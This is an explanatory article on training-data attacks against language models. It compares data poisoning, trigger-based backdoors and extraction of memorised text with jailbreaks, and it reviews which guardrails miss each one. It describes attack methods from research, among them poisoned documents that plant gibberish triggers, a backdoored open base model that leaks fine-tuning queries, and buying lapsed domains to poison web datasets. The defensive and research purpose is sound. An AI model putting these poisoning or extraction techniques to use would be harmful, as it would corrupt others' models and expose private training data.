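# Training-data attacks on large language models, and why guardrails can miss them

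## What are guardrails, and where does training data come in?

A large language model is a program that predicts text. It reads and writes in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. It writes by choosing a likely token, adding it to the passage and predicting again. The probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which training sets by running the model over trillions of tokens of existing text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that have had further training and run inside additional software.

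Guardrails are measures meant to stop a model from giving unwanted output. Developers can train them into the weights or place them around the model as filters. The best-known way to get past them is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do what its guardrails should prevent, without changing the weights. Training-data attacks either alter what a model learns from or recover what it learned from. In *Security Concerns for Large Language Models*, Li and Fung make a similar distinction between attacks at inference time, when a finished model answers prompts, and attacks at training time. Recovering training text does not fit neatly into either category, because the attacker queries a finished model to get material that went in during training.

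Suppose a company builds a customer-service chatbot by further training an existing model on its archive of support tickets, each of which pairs a customer's message with an employee's reply. In one ticket, somebody has planted an instruction to promise a full refund to anyone who uses a certain unusual phrase. Another contains a mobile number that a customer gave so the company could call her back. The planted instruction threatens the model's behaviour, while the phone number puts the customer's privacy at risk even though no attacker put it there.

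### From web crawl to chatbot

Most commercial developers keep their training data private. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, publishes its own, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of one model family's development, from raw web pages to finished chatbot.

Collection began with Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, which supplied 252.6 billion documents. Simple rules removed pages that were from blocklisted spam and adult sites, not in English, too short, too long, repetitive or full of symbols. That left 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. A classifier then scored each page for quality. In the final mix of about 5.9 trillion tokens, web pages make up 76 percent and academic PDFs 14 percent, with code and mathematics supplying nearly all the rest. Wikipedia accounts for 0.04 percent. Pages with the best scores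 can appear up to seven times, so a planted page that scored well could be repeated just as often.

At this stage, the training data comes from people who write on the web, and any of them could tamper with it. An attacker doesn't need to own a site, because outsiders can add text to other people's pages through public discussion interfaces, as Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. The US standards agency NIST (2025) also notes that some datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses, and that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content.

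Commercial models draw on more sources. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes Anthropic's list of training data sources for Claude 4: the public web, third parties, data-labelling services, paid contractors, users who opted in, and data generated inside the company. Anthropic's notice on model training adds that the company's crawler doesn't access password-protected pages and follows robots.txt, a file that lists what crawlers should avoid on a site. These rules respect site owners' wishes but have no bearing on whether a public page is trustworthy.

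Pretraining, the first and largest training stage, turns this text into weights. For a text with tokens x₁ to xₙ, training adjusts the weights to lower the loss

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁),

which means raising the probability of each token that actually came next. Nothing in the formula marks a sentence as true, private or planted. The Olmo team followed this with a shorter stage on 100 billion more selectively chosen tokens, much of it text that other models had generated. About 6 percent of that stage consists of question-and-answer material made from Reddit posts, so public writing enters a second time in a new form.

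The result, a base model, continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Alignment training then trains the model to follow instructions and refuse some requests. It starts with instruction tuning, where the model learns from prompts paired with good answers. Instruction tuning for Olmo 3 Instruct, the chatbot version, used about 2.15 million prompts. About 302,000 came from WildChat, a collection of real people's conversations with a chatbot, and about 110,000 came from three safety datasets. Other models wrote many of the answers.

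*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) notes that attacks after pretraining need access to some part of the pipeline that arbitrary web users cannot reach. WildChat is a partial exception because members of the public typed the prompts, but they did not write the replies used for training, which are what instruction tuning teaches a model to produce. People who write those replies have more direct control. Developers often gather such data from outside contractors, and *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) raises the possibility that adversaries could infiltrate them, but notes that researchers have studied the practicality of this less well.

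Preference training then shows the model better and worse answers to the same prompt. In the classic scheme, which NIST illustrates with OpenAI's InstructGPT, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training adjusts the chatbot's weights to favour answers that the second model scores highly. The Olmo team relied heavily on models for this step. For many of its pairs, a large model wrote the preferred answer and a much smaller one wrote the rejected answer. A dishonest rater could corrupt the classic scheme, while in Olmo's case the risk comes from whoever controls the models that write or judge the answers.

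The company with the support tickets is fine-tuning a model, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. Many providers sell this as a service in which the customer uploads examples and gets back a customised model. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) groups attackers by what they can access. Some can only add examples to the training data. Others can edit the weights, or publish a tampered-with adapter, a small add-on set of weights that other people download. A third group are paying customers who upload data to a provider's fine-tuning service and see only the resulting model's output. The refund ticket is the first and simplest case, in which the attacker adds bad examples to somebody else's data. An outsider who files a ticket through the support form controls the customer's message, while a contractor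 who prepares the archive for upload can also rewrite the employee's reply.

Once a model is deployed, users send it prompts, and the company may add standing instructions and documents fetched for each question. Tampering with these inputs doesn't change the model's weights. However, some conversations become training data for later models. Anthropic lists chats that users submit as feedback, chats from users who have opted in, and chats flagged for breaking its usage policy.

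### Poisoning, backdoors, memorisation and extraction

Poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Some sources, including NIST, also use the word for tampering directly with the weights or the training process, but here it refers only to data. The planted refund ticket is an attempt at poisoning. Whether one such ticket would be enough depends on factors that later experiments address.

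A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The model behaves normally on all other inputs, so the backdoor is hard to notice. Poisoning can also change a model's behaviour without a backdoor, for instance by making it less likely to refuse harmful requests in general.

The trigger is the word, phrase or other feature of the input that activates the backdoor. In the example, it is the unusual phrase. An attacker would want the trigger to be rare, because a common phrase would soon produce strange refunds and a complaint to the provider. Triggers do not have to be fixed strings. Li and colleagues list topics, long templates and a change of language among the forms researchers have used.

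A model has memorised a particular piece of training text when its weights store the text in a way that lets someone recover it. Training can make one exact continuation so probable that the model reproduces it. After the customer's name and the opening words of her ticket, for example, the most likely next tokens may be the digits of her phone number. Although text can be recovered this way, Anthropic fairly describes the mechanism when it tells users that models do not store text like a database, since the weights contain no file of tickets to look up.

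Extraction means getting a model to output memorised training text, verbatim or nearly so. According to NIST, it generally works better when the attacker already has more of the surrounding text, because a longer and more exact opening narrows down what can follow. Model extraction, by contrast, means stealing information about the model itself, such as its weights or architecture.

### What each guardrail inspects

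Developers can intervene before training, in the weights, around the running model and before release. The measures differ in what they look at.

| Guardrail | When it acts | What it inspects |
|---|---|---|
| Data filter | Before training | Documents or training examples |
| Trained refusal | While the model answers | The prompt, through the model's own weights |
| Input filter | Before the model processes a prompt | The prompt |
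| Output filter | Before the user sees an answer | The answer |
| Pre-release test | Before the public gets access | A sample of the model's behaviour |

Data filters mostly began as quality control. Removing spam and duplicates makes training more efficient, and many published pipelines now also check for harmful or sensitive content, as *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026) describes. Anthropic lists deduplication and classification among the methods it used for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Filters for personal data need finer judgements. For its PDFs, the Olmo team used one language model to look for sensitive personal details and a second to identify the document type, so that the filter could keep a conference paper that listed its authors' employers but remove a bank statement. This removed 4.9 percent of the PDFs that had reached that step. However,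 the first model saw only the opening page of each file, so it would have missed personal details on later pages.

In the support tickets, a search for strings of digits would probably find the mobile number, if the company thought to run one. The planted instruction is harder to find because a polite promise of a refund is neither toxic nor badly written, and it resembles the honest tickets around it. For data fetched from the web, NIST recommends an integrity check in which the publisher issues a cryptographic fingerprint of each file and the downloader checks that the file still matches it. This catches a page that somebody swapped after publication, but not one that was already bad when the publisher took the fingerprint. NIST acknowledges that finding poisoned text within a large corpus may be very difficult.

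Trained refusals come from alignment training, which uses examples like those in Olmo's safety datasets to make a refusal the probable continuation of certain kinds of prompt. No separate step checks the prompt or the response. The examples determine which prompts the model refuses, and few developers would think to include ones about refunds. Refusals also depend on the same weights that fine-tuning changes, so a customer's later training can weaken the provider's refusals.

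Input and output filters sit outside those weights. They may be keyword lists, statistical checks for odd-looking text, or separate language models that classify a message as harmful. An input filter checks the customer's message, which is still a question about a bill even if it contains an unusual phrase. An output filter checks the answer. It could block anything shaped like a phone number, but it would then also block the company's own helpline unless someone had listed the exception. It can't distinguish a number the model made up from one it memorised without something to compare the answer with, such as the original tickets. NIST warns that models used as filters can themselves be attacked and may fail on the same inputs as the model they monitor.

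Developers can test a model's behaviour directly before release. In *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Verma, Krishna and colleagues (2025) compare ordinary evaluation to running a program's existing tests, and red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, to finding new bugs and writing tests for them. Developers also use the results to choose other guardrails. For example, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as Claude Opus 5, based on its assessments. But testers can try only a tiny share of possible prompts. If the company with the new chatbot tested it on a thousand typical customer questions and none contained the trigger phrase, every answer could be correct even with the backdoor in place.

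The provider tested its model before the company uploaded any tickets, so those tests could not cover the refund instruction or the phone number. NIST's outline of how businesses adopt language models includes an evaluation after fine-tuning, but in this example the company would be responsible for that evaluation and had no reason to suspect its own archive.

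## How does a training-data attack differ from a jailbreak?

A customer who persuades the support chatbot to write an insulting poem about its owner has jailbroken it, and the effect ends with the conversation. The refund rule and the phone number persist across conversations because fine-tuning put them into the weights before anyone typed a prompt. Jailbreaks, poisoning and extraction also differ in what the attacker needs, whom they harm and how they would be fixed.

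| | Jailbreak | Poisoning | Extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker must control | The prompt | Some of the training data and, for most backdoors, a later prompt | The prompt |
| When it takes place | After release | Before or during training, with effects after release | After release, on text that went in during training |
| What it changes | The output of one conversation | The weights | Nothing in the model |
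| Who suffers | Targets of whatever the output helps someone do, and the provider | People who use or rely on the model | People and firms whose text the model memorised |
| How long it lasts | One conversation, though the prompt may work again until the provider blocks it | Until retraining or removal, unless later training weakens it | As long as the weights hold the text, and nobody can recall a copy |
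| What would repair it | Refusals that cover more kinds of prompt | Retraining without the poison, or removing the learned behaviour | Retraining without the text, or in a way that memorises less |

Training-data extraction and jailbreaking both start with a person sending prompts to a finished model, so an input filter may have little basis for distinguishing them. They differ in what counts as success. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) points out that "harmful" output has no formal definition, and that researchers often ask another language model to judge whether a jailbreak worked. A researcher who has the original text can check an extraction by comparing the model's output with that text.

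To use a backdoor, an attacker usually needs to control some of the training data and, later, a prompt. The attacker doesn't need to control the prompt if ordinary users will type the trigger anyway, for instance because it is a product's name. It is hard to predict how long a backdoor will last. Rando and colleagues note that later training stages can overwrite poison from earlier ones, while NIST cites research in which backdoors survived both a customer's fine-tuning and additional safety training.

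Security engineers also sort attacks by the property they damage. Poisoning damages a model's integrity (the system doing what its owner intended), while extraction damages the confidentiality of its training data (information reaching only people entitled to it). The security non-profit OWASP classes poisoning as an integrity attack in *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, an entry in its list of the main risks to language-model applications. The list has a separate entry for disclosure of sensitive information. NIST makes the same distinction but calls confidentiality "privacy". It puts jailbreaks under a separate attacker goal, misuse enablement, which covers attempts to get around restrictions on output.

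These categories describe goals, and one technique can serve several. NIST's example is a poisoner who plants a word that works as a universal jailbreak. In an experiment in *Privacy Collapse* (2026), tampering with integrity damaged confidentiality. Researchers fine-tuned four models on examples in which the assistant was especially helpful whenever a trigger word appeared. The models handled private information normally on ordinary prompts but disclosed more of it when the trigger was present. The test measured inappropriate sharing rather than memorisation, so a check for memorised training text would have missed the problem.

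### Exploits and vulnerabilities

In 2023, researchers extracted training data from ChatGPT by asking it to repeat a word forever. They borrowed a distinction from software security between a vulnerability, which is a flaw that someone could attack, and an exploit, which is a particular attack on that flaw. Their exploit was the prompt, and the vulnerability was that the model had memorised some of its training data and that an odd request could push it out of its chat behaviour, back towards continuing text as a base model does.

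A provider can block that exploit by training the model to refuse endless repetition or by filtering out prompts that ask for it. Neither measure removes the memorised text, which remains a highly probable continuation in certain contexts. A prompt that looks nothing like the blocked one may still lead the model into such a context. Rando and colleagues observe that providers often respond to a newly reported attack with a filter or some fine-tuning aimed at that attack. They also warn that a model's failure to produce information doesn't reliably prove that the information has gone from its weights.

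Jailbreaks also exploit vulnerabilities. NIST attributes many jailbreaks to prompts that the model can understand but that its safety training examples didn't cover. If a provider closed that gap completely, so that the model refused everything it should, jailbreaks would stop working. But the phone number would still be in the weights, and later fine-tuning could weaken the refusals that kept the model from revealing it.

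The distinction also applies to backdoors. The exploit is a prompt containing the trigger, and the vulnerability is the association that training built between the trigger and the planted behaviour. If the company learned the unusual phrase, a filter that blocked it would stop most of the false refunds, but the company doesn't know the phrase. Blocking one extraction prompt achieves less, because many prompts may retrieve the same memorised text, while a backdoor can depend on a single phrase. The archive is also flawed. If the company trains next year's chatbot on the same tickets, the new model may learn the refund rule again.

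A better repair would remove the association without requiring anyone to find the trigger. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) tests a method that uses known backdoors to eliminate unknown ones. On three open models with 7 or 8 billion weights, the method cut the average success rate of the unknown triggers, which ranged from one word to a paragraph, to between 2.9 and 5.9 percent. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026), researchers planted eight backdoors, such as one that switched the output to French and another that forced a fixed sentence. They then removed one at a time and measured the effect on the others. If removing a known backdoor reliably weakens unknown ones, defenders can work on the vulnerability directly. The evidence so far comes from backdoors that researchers planted, and a trigger that works 3 percent of the time may still be enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

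### Cases on the boundary

Some extraction attacks need a jailbreak first. Researchers who extracted books from production models in January 2026 had to jailbreak some of those models before they would continue the text. The repeated-word prompt also fits both definitions, since it got ChatGPT past a guardrail without changing its weights. The jailbreak and the extraction need different fixes. Stronger refusals make the jailbreak harder, but only less memorisation reduces what a successful one can recover.

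Uploading harmful examples to a provider's fine-tuning service is harder to classify. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, count this as data poisoning, alongside text that an attacker plants on the web. NIST instead lists "fine-tuning circumvention" as a form of misuse by someone with control over the model. *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (2025), a survey of jailbreaks, includes tampering with training data among its jailbreak methods. On the definitions used here, uploading such examples is poisoning, because the customer adds training data to change how the model behaves, and this changes the weights. It is unusual, though, because the person who supplies the bad data also owns the resulting model. The damage resembles that of a jailbreak, but the customer no longer needs a clever prompt for each request.

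Bowen and colleagues' third scenario has no attacker. A company wants a politically balanced model for editing news articles but accidentally collects training articles that lean one way. The model may end up as biased as if someone had planned it, and the same data checks might catch both accidental and deliberate bias, but a definition that requires an attacker excludes accidents like this.

Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they search a store of documents for each question and add what they find to the prompt. Agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software tools, may also save notes to a memory and read them later. An attacker who plants text in either place can affect many conversations without changing the model's weights. Researchers often call this poisoning too. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to deployed systems, cites a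 2024 attack on agents' memories and knowledge bases named AgentPoison, and OWASP's definition of data poisoning includes "embedding data", the numerical form in which such stores often hold text. NIST instead classifies tampering with documents that a model reads at runtime as indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker gets instructions into the prompt through outside material.

The difference in how the two attacks are repaired is a good reason to side with NIST on this. If the refund instruction were in a document store, the company could stop the false refunds by deleting the document. When the instruction is in the weights, the company has to retrain the model after deleting the ticket. OWASP itself recommends keeping user-supplied information in a searchable store, partly because developers can then change it without retraining. Deleting a poisoned document may not be enough if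 the chatbot's conversations become training data, because a later model can learn from replies the document influenced.

### Base models that leak their users' data

In the most troublesome boundary case, the attacker plants a backdoor in one model to extract someone else's data from a model fine-tuned from it. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) took the role of a dishonest publisher of open models in *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR. Before release, the publisher trains the model to respond to a secret instruction by repeating user queries from its training data. The model learns to connect the instruction with whatever queries it was trained on, rather than with a fixed list, so after a company fine-tunes it on private data, the same instruction makes the company's finished chatbot repeat the company's own queries. The team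 tried this on four open models with 3 to 32 billion weights, fine-tuning them on sets of 5,000 examples that barely overlapped with the attacker's. At best, it recovered 76.3 percent of the private queries word for word. That rose to 94.9 percent on the largest model when the attacker also knew the first word of every query and how many queries began with each word.

The publisher needs only the ability to send prompts to the finished chatbot. A company that chose its base model on benchmark scores would have had no warning, because the backdoored models scored within about one point of clean ones on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The team drew 2,000 outputs for each opening word it judged likely, but many were invented queries or only partly correct. A real attacker would have no originals to compare them with and would have to guess which were genuine. Sending so many prompts might also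 attract attention.

Zhang and colleagues found that protection against jailbreaks can do little to stop a training-data attack. They added 1,000 examples of refusals to the fine-tuning data for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B model. This cut the success rate of harmful test requests from 82 to 32 percent, while the training-data attack's average match rose from 29.8 to 33.9 percent. Average match measures how much of each output agreed with a real query from its first word onwards. Longer fine-tuning on clean private data made the attack more effective because the model memorised more of the data. In that test, the average match rose from 10.5 percent after one pass through the data to 62.9 percent after ten.

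Searching for the backdoor worked only when the attacker had chosen the trigger carelessly. When the trigger was an ordinary request, a reworded version of it recovered 26.7 percent of the queries, compared with 4.6 percent from a clean model, which would have given a suspicious developer a clue. When the trigger was a meaningless string, the reworded request recovered only 6.2 percent, so a tester who didn't know the trigger could barely have detected the backdoor, even though the real trigger still recovered 35.9 percent.

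Zhang and colleagues conclude that none of the defences they examined was satisfactory, yet one change they report all but stopped the attack. Several popular fine-tuning tools, by default, train a model to predict the user's query as well as the reply. If a training example has n tokens and the first m are the query, a developer can leave the query out of the loss:

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁), for t from m + 1 to n.

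The query stays in the model's input, but training no longer rewards the model for predicting the query's words. On Qwen2.5-7B, this change reduced the average match from 29.8 to 5.2 percent, which is lower than the 13.4 percent for a model trained with the usual loss and no backdoor. For the support chatbot, it would greatly reduce the risk of someone extracting a phone number from a customer's message. It would not help if the employee's reply repeated the number, because replies still count toward the loss. Zhang and colleagues studied only the extraction of queries.

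Earlier versions of the attack required the attacker to start with more information. Li and colleagues credit a 2024 method, Privacy Backdoors, with shifting privacy attacks from tampering with the victim's fine-tuning data to tampering with the base model's weights. That method made it easier to tell whether a given text had been in the fine-tuning data, so the attacker needed a candidate text to test. Rashid, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Forget to Flourish*, recovered the text itself, but their attacker had to know how each passage began. They altered the base model so that it assigned low probability to distorted versions of the passages, which made the model overfit to the real ones during later fine-tuning.

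### One class or two, and how new?

Neither poisoning nor extraction is new, although calling training-data attacks an "emerging class" suggests that they are new and belong together. NIST dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers corrupted the data from which a security system learned to recognise computer worms. This was an attack on availability, meant to make the system useless. Backdoors came later. In 2017 researchers poisoned an image classifier so that it mislabelled any picture containing a small added patch. NIST credits Carlini and colleagues with the first practical demonstration of extraction from language models, in 2019. They hid made-up sequences in the training data and measured how easily they could recover them. Extraction from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, followed in 2021.

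Developments since 2025 mostly concern how far the attacks reach. Researchers reported in October 2025 that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays nearly constant as models and datasets grow, and the book extractions of January 2026 involved production models. Attacks that combine the two families have also multiplied. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) argues that tampered weights are bad at capturing random strings, such as passwords, so it puts the attack in the program code that comes with a downloaded model. *From Efficiency to Leakage* (2026) considers organisations that fine-tune a model together without showing one another their data, where an attacker rigs a shared adapter to reconstruct one member's data. These combined attacks can fairly be called emerging, although work from 2017 had already used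 a model's spare capacity to carry data out.

It is more doubtful whether poisoning and extraction form one class. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists jailbreaks, prompt injection, and poisoning with backdoors as three major threats to language models, and its poisoning category does not include extraction. There are good reasons to separate the two. Poisoning puts something into a model, while extraction takes something out, and the attackers may be unconnected. An attacker can extract training data that nobody has tampered with, and can plant a backdoor through a dataset that contains nothing private.

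The argument for treating poisoning and leakage as one class is that in both cases training has made an unusual continuation probable, and filters that examine only prompts and answers don't remove it from the weights. Poisoning can also increase leakage. In *Truth Serum* (2022), attacks that poisoned less than 0.1 percent of the training data made models leak more about other people's examples. The paper connects research on integrity with research on privacy, which it describes as two long and independent lines of work. A company that assigned poisoning to its security team and leakage to its privacy team could miss such an attack.

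The umbrella term is therefore more useful for deciding where to put safeguards than for describing attackers. One safeguard, differential privacy, applies to both families. It adds noise during training to limit the influence of any single example, which restricts both the effect of a poisoned example and what an attacker can extract. In its basic form, adding or removing one example can change the probability of any training outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε is a number the developer chooses. For k examples, the limit rises to e^(kε), so a customer whose number appears in one ticket gets much stronger protection than the company gets against someone who plants two hundred. Differential privacy can also make a model much less accurate. When Zhang and colleagues applied it to a model fine-tuned on mathematics problems, the leak almost disappeared, but accuracy fell from 14 percent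 to less than 5.

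## How many poisoned documents does it take to plant a backdoor?

Until recently, researchers measured poisoning attacks as a share of the training data, often 0.1 percent. By that measure large models looked fairly safe, because they train on so much text that most attackers could not plant a thousandth of it. In October 2025, a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities reported that the share hardly matters. In their experiments, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in both the smallest model and the largest, which had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text. But the planted behaviour was harmless, the models were modest in size, and the team put the documents directly into the training data.

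### How a document teaches a trigger

The team's backdoor made a model write gibberish. Each poisoned document opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a long run of random tokens. The model learns nothing unusual from the ordinary text. After the trigger, it predicts more sensible prose but the document contains random tokens, so the loss is very large, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it.

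The random tokens differ from document to document, so learning one document's gibberish doesn't help the model predict the next document's. The documents share only the trigger and the lack of any pattern after it. The best prediction after the trigger therefore spreads probability thinly over the whole vocabulary, and each poisoned document pushes the model further towards that prediction. A trained model that picks its next token from such a flat distribution writes gibberish.

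Clean documents train the model to write sensible text when the trigger is absent, but they don't teach it what should follow the trigger, because a well-chosen trigger doesn't occur in ordinary writing. A tester who uses ordinary prompts therefore sees only the behaviour that the clean documents shaped. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Alexandra Souly and colleagues poisoned Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and compared it with the original on eight standard tests. No score changed by more than one percentage point.

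The team also tried strings that resembled the trigger. Some activated the backdoor just after poisoning, but after a little more training on clean data, the model could distinguish them from the real trigger. A tester who guessed nearly the right string would then have seen almost no sign of the backdoor.

### When researchers counted in percentages

The percentage assumption shaped the first experiments that poisoned pretraining and tested whether the effect survived alignment training. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens. Poison made up 0.1 percent of those tokens and was written as chats between a user and an assistant. The team tested four attacks separately, then put every model through instruction tuning and preference training on clean data.

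| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger? | Result after alignment training |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Gibberish in reply to as many as 100 percent of triggered prompts |
| Repeating the text of the prompt, which may be private | Yes | Above 1 billion weights, leaked more than clean models did under a handcrafted prompt attack |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent rise in unsafe answers |
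| Preferring one product to another, or stating a false fact | No | A consistent bias towards the attacker's choice |

Three of the four attacks survived, all but the one aimed at refusals, at least by the team's measure, which used a second model to judge whether each answer was unsafe. The trigger still had an effect, since poisoned models often produced incoherent text when it was present. Zhang and colleagues suspected that their briefly trained models weren't capable enough to learn something as complicated as answering a harmful request coherently. If so, a more capable model might learn it, and the failure is weak evidence that refusals are safe from this kind of attack.

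The team then reduced the amount of poison in the gibberish attack. A tenth of the original amount worked about as well, and the effect was still clear at 0.001 percent, which is only 1 million of the 100 billion training tokens. But because every model had trained on 100 billion tokens, the experiment couldn't show whether the percentage of poisoned tokens mattered or their total number.

### The 72 models

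Souly and colleagues separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the data by keeping the number fixed while the clean data grew. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each got about 20 tokens per weight, the "Chinchilla-optimal" rule of thumb for using a fixed computing budget well, which meant 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount, which extended the range down to 6 billion tokens. For each of these eight set-ups, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They ran every combination three times, which produced 72 models.

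They measured success by perplexity, which expresses how unpredictable a text is. For a text of n tokens with loss L,

perplexity = e^(L/n).

A perplexity of 20 means that, on average, the next token was as hard to predict as a random pick from 20 equally likely options. The team gave each model 300 passages it had not trained on, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the perplexity of the text it generated next. A rise of more than 50 meant that the text had visibly degraded. Gibberish suits these experiments because researchers can test for it during pretraining. A backdoor that switches off refusals is harder to study because a base model hasn't yet been trained to refuse requests.

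The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size tested, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training.

The largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens. The 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016 percent of that, or about 416,000 tokens, which is some 1,660 per document (the team reports an average of 1,680; the difference is rounding). Under the older assumption that an attacker needs 0.1 percent of the training data, the attack would have taken 260 million tokens, or about 156,000 documents of the same length. The same calculation for the other model sizes shows how far a fixed number of documents diverges from a fixed percentage of the data.

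| Weights | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed to reach 0.1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,200 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 84,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 156,000 |

The timing of the effect is better evidence than the final scores. In the curves in Anthropic's summary of the study, models with 500 poisoned documents began to produce gibberish after 20 to 25 percent of training. With 250 documents, most began about halfway through. In both cases, models of all sizes had trained on roughly 100 to 150 poisoned documents by then.

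With 250 documents, the smallest model was harder to poison than the others. Its backdoor appeared only about three quarters of the way through training, and its perplexity rose by about 240, compared with 400 to 500 for the others. "Near-constant" therefore allows for some variation. With 500 documents, the four models' curves largely overlapped.

In additional runs, models with 600 million weights trained on half, the usual or twice the usual amount of text, and the backdoor appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents each time. In the main series, model size and data size had grown together. Larger models learn more from each example, which could have made up for the extra clean text. The additional runs help rule this out as the whole explanation because they varied the amount of text while keeping model size fixed.

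In a second set of experiments, the team resumed training Pythia from a checkpoint halfway through its original run and taught it a different behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. Across poisoned shares of 0.1 to 5 percent of the data, success again depended on the number of poisoned samples the model had seen. The team also poisoned Pythia about a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway, and almost at the end. With the learning rate held equal, the model learned the backdoor after about four fully poisoned batches each time, so longer clean training beforehand did not protect it. Fine-tuning experiments in the same study gave similar results.

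### Why would the number stay the same?

The study offers a partial explanation. Training adjusts the model's weights in steps, each based on the average over a batch of text, which in the Pythia runs held 1,024 sequences. When the team packed more poison into each batch, the attack needed more poisoned samples in total. Souly and colleagues therefore suggest that a model must take a certain number of successive steps that each include some poison. Ten poisoned documents contribute to only one step if they share a batch, but to ten if they are in separate batches. A few hundred documents scattered through billions of tokens will nearly all fall in different batches, and adding clean text only lengthens the gaps between them.

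The gaps between poisoned documents could still matter if the model forgot the trigger before the next one arrived. Further clean training did weaken the backdoors in these experiments, but too slowly for that to happen. The team presents its account as a hypothesis, and it doesn't explain why the threshold lay between 100 and 250 documents.

A more mathematical explanation comes from Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*. They analyse a network so small that they can solve it exactly, a single artificial neuron that sorts inputs into two classes. The attacker controls a fraction π of the examples in one class and adds a trigger of strength α to them, where a stronger trigger moves an input further from the ordinary data. The neuron computes

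f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c.

Training sets the numbers w, β and c, while u is a direction along which the neuron detects a feature. If β is zero, the neuron is a linear classifier. Poisoning then gives the trigger's direction a weight proportional to πα, and a triggered input lies a distance α along that direction, so the push towards the wrong class is proportional to πα². If β is not zero, the neuron also has a squared term, and training can turn u towards the trigger so that this term detects it. The term's output is then proportional to α², and training gives it a weight proportional to πα², so the push is proportional to πα⁴.

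As the poisoned fraction π shrinks, the trigger must get stronger for the attack to stay equally successful. Its strength must grow as π^(−1/2) in a linear model, but only as π^(−1/4) in a model that learns its own features. With a hundredth of the poison, the trigger must be ten times as strong in the linear model and about three times as strong in the other. Small image classifiers showed the same ordering. The theory also helps explain why clean tests reveal so little. When π is small, the effect on clean accuracy is proportional to π², so halving the poison cuts that effect to a quarter.

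The result fits the language-model experiments only loosely. The poisoned share fell 22-fold from the smallest to the largest model in the main series. Under the feature-learning formula, the trigger would have needed to become about 2.2 times as strong, but the team used the same trigger throughout. The theory also assumes unlimited data, so it describes only the share of documents that are poisoned, not their number. Seddik and Seddik show why a model that learns features is easier to poison than a linear one, which is a weaker claim than that the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant.

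Percentages still matter for a different kind of damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse models became at predicting ordinary text as the poisoned share ε grew. The relative rise in perplexity roughly followed a power law,

Δ ≈ C εᵃ,

where C and a depended on the model's size and how long it had trained. An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything must compete with all the clean text, which pulls the same predictions the other way, so more clean text means less damage. A rare trigger faces no such competition. That difference is probably the simplest reason why a backdoor can depend on a count while general damage depends on a share.

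### Getting documents into the training data

An outsider has to get poisoned text past the people who collect the data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to do this, both of which exploit the delay between one person checking a page and another copying it.

When a dataset is only a list of web addresses, an attacker can buy lapsed domains on the list, as NIST also warns. The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01 percent of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large collections of captioned pictures. To check that people still downloaded such datasets, they bought some of the lapsed domains and logged the requests, returning an error in place of every image. In six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

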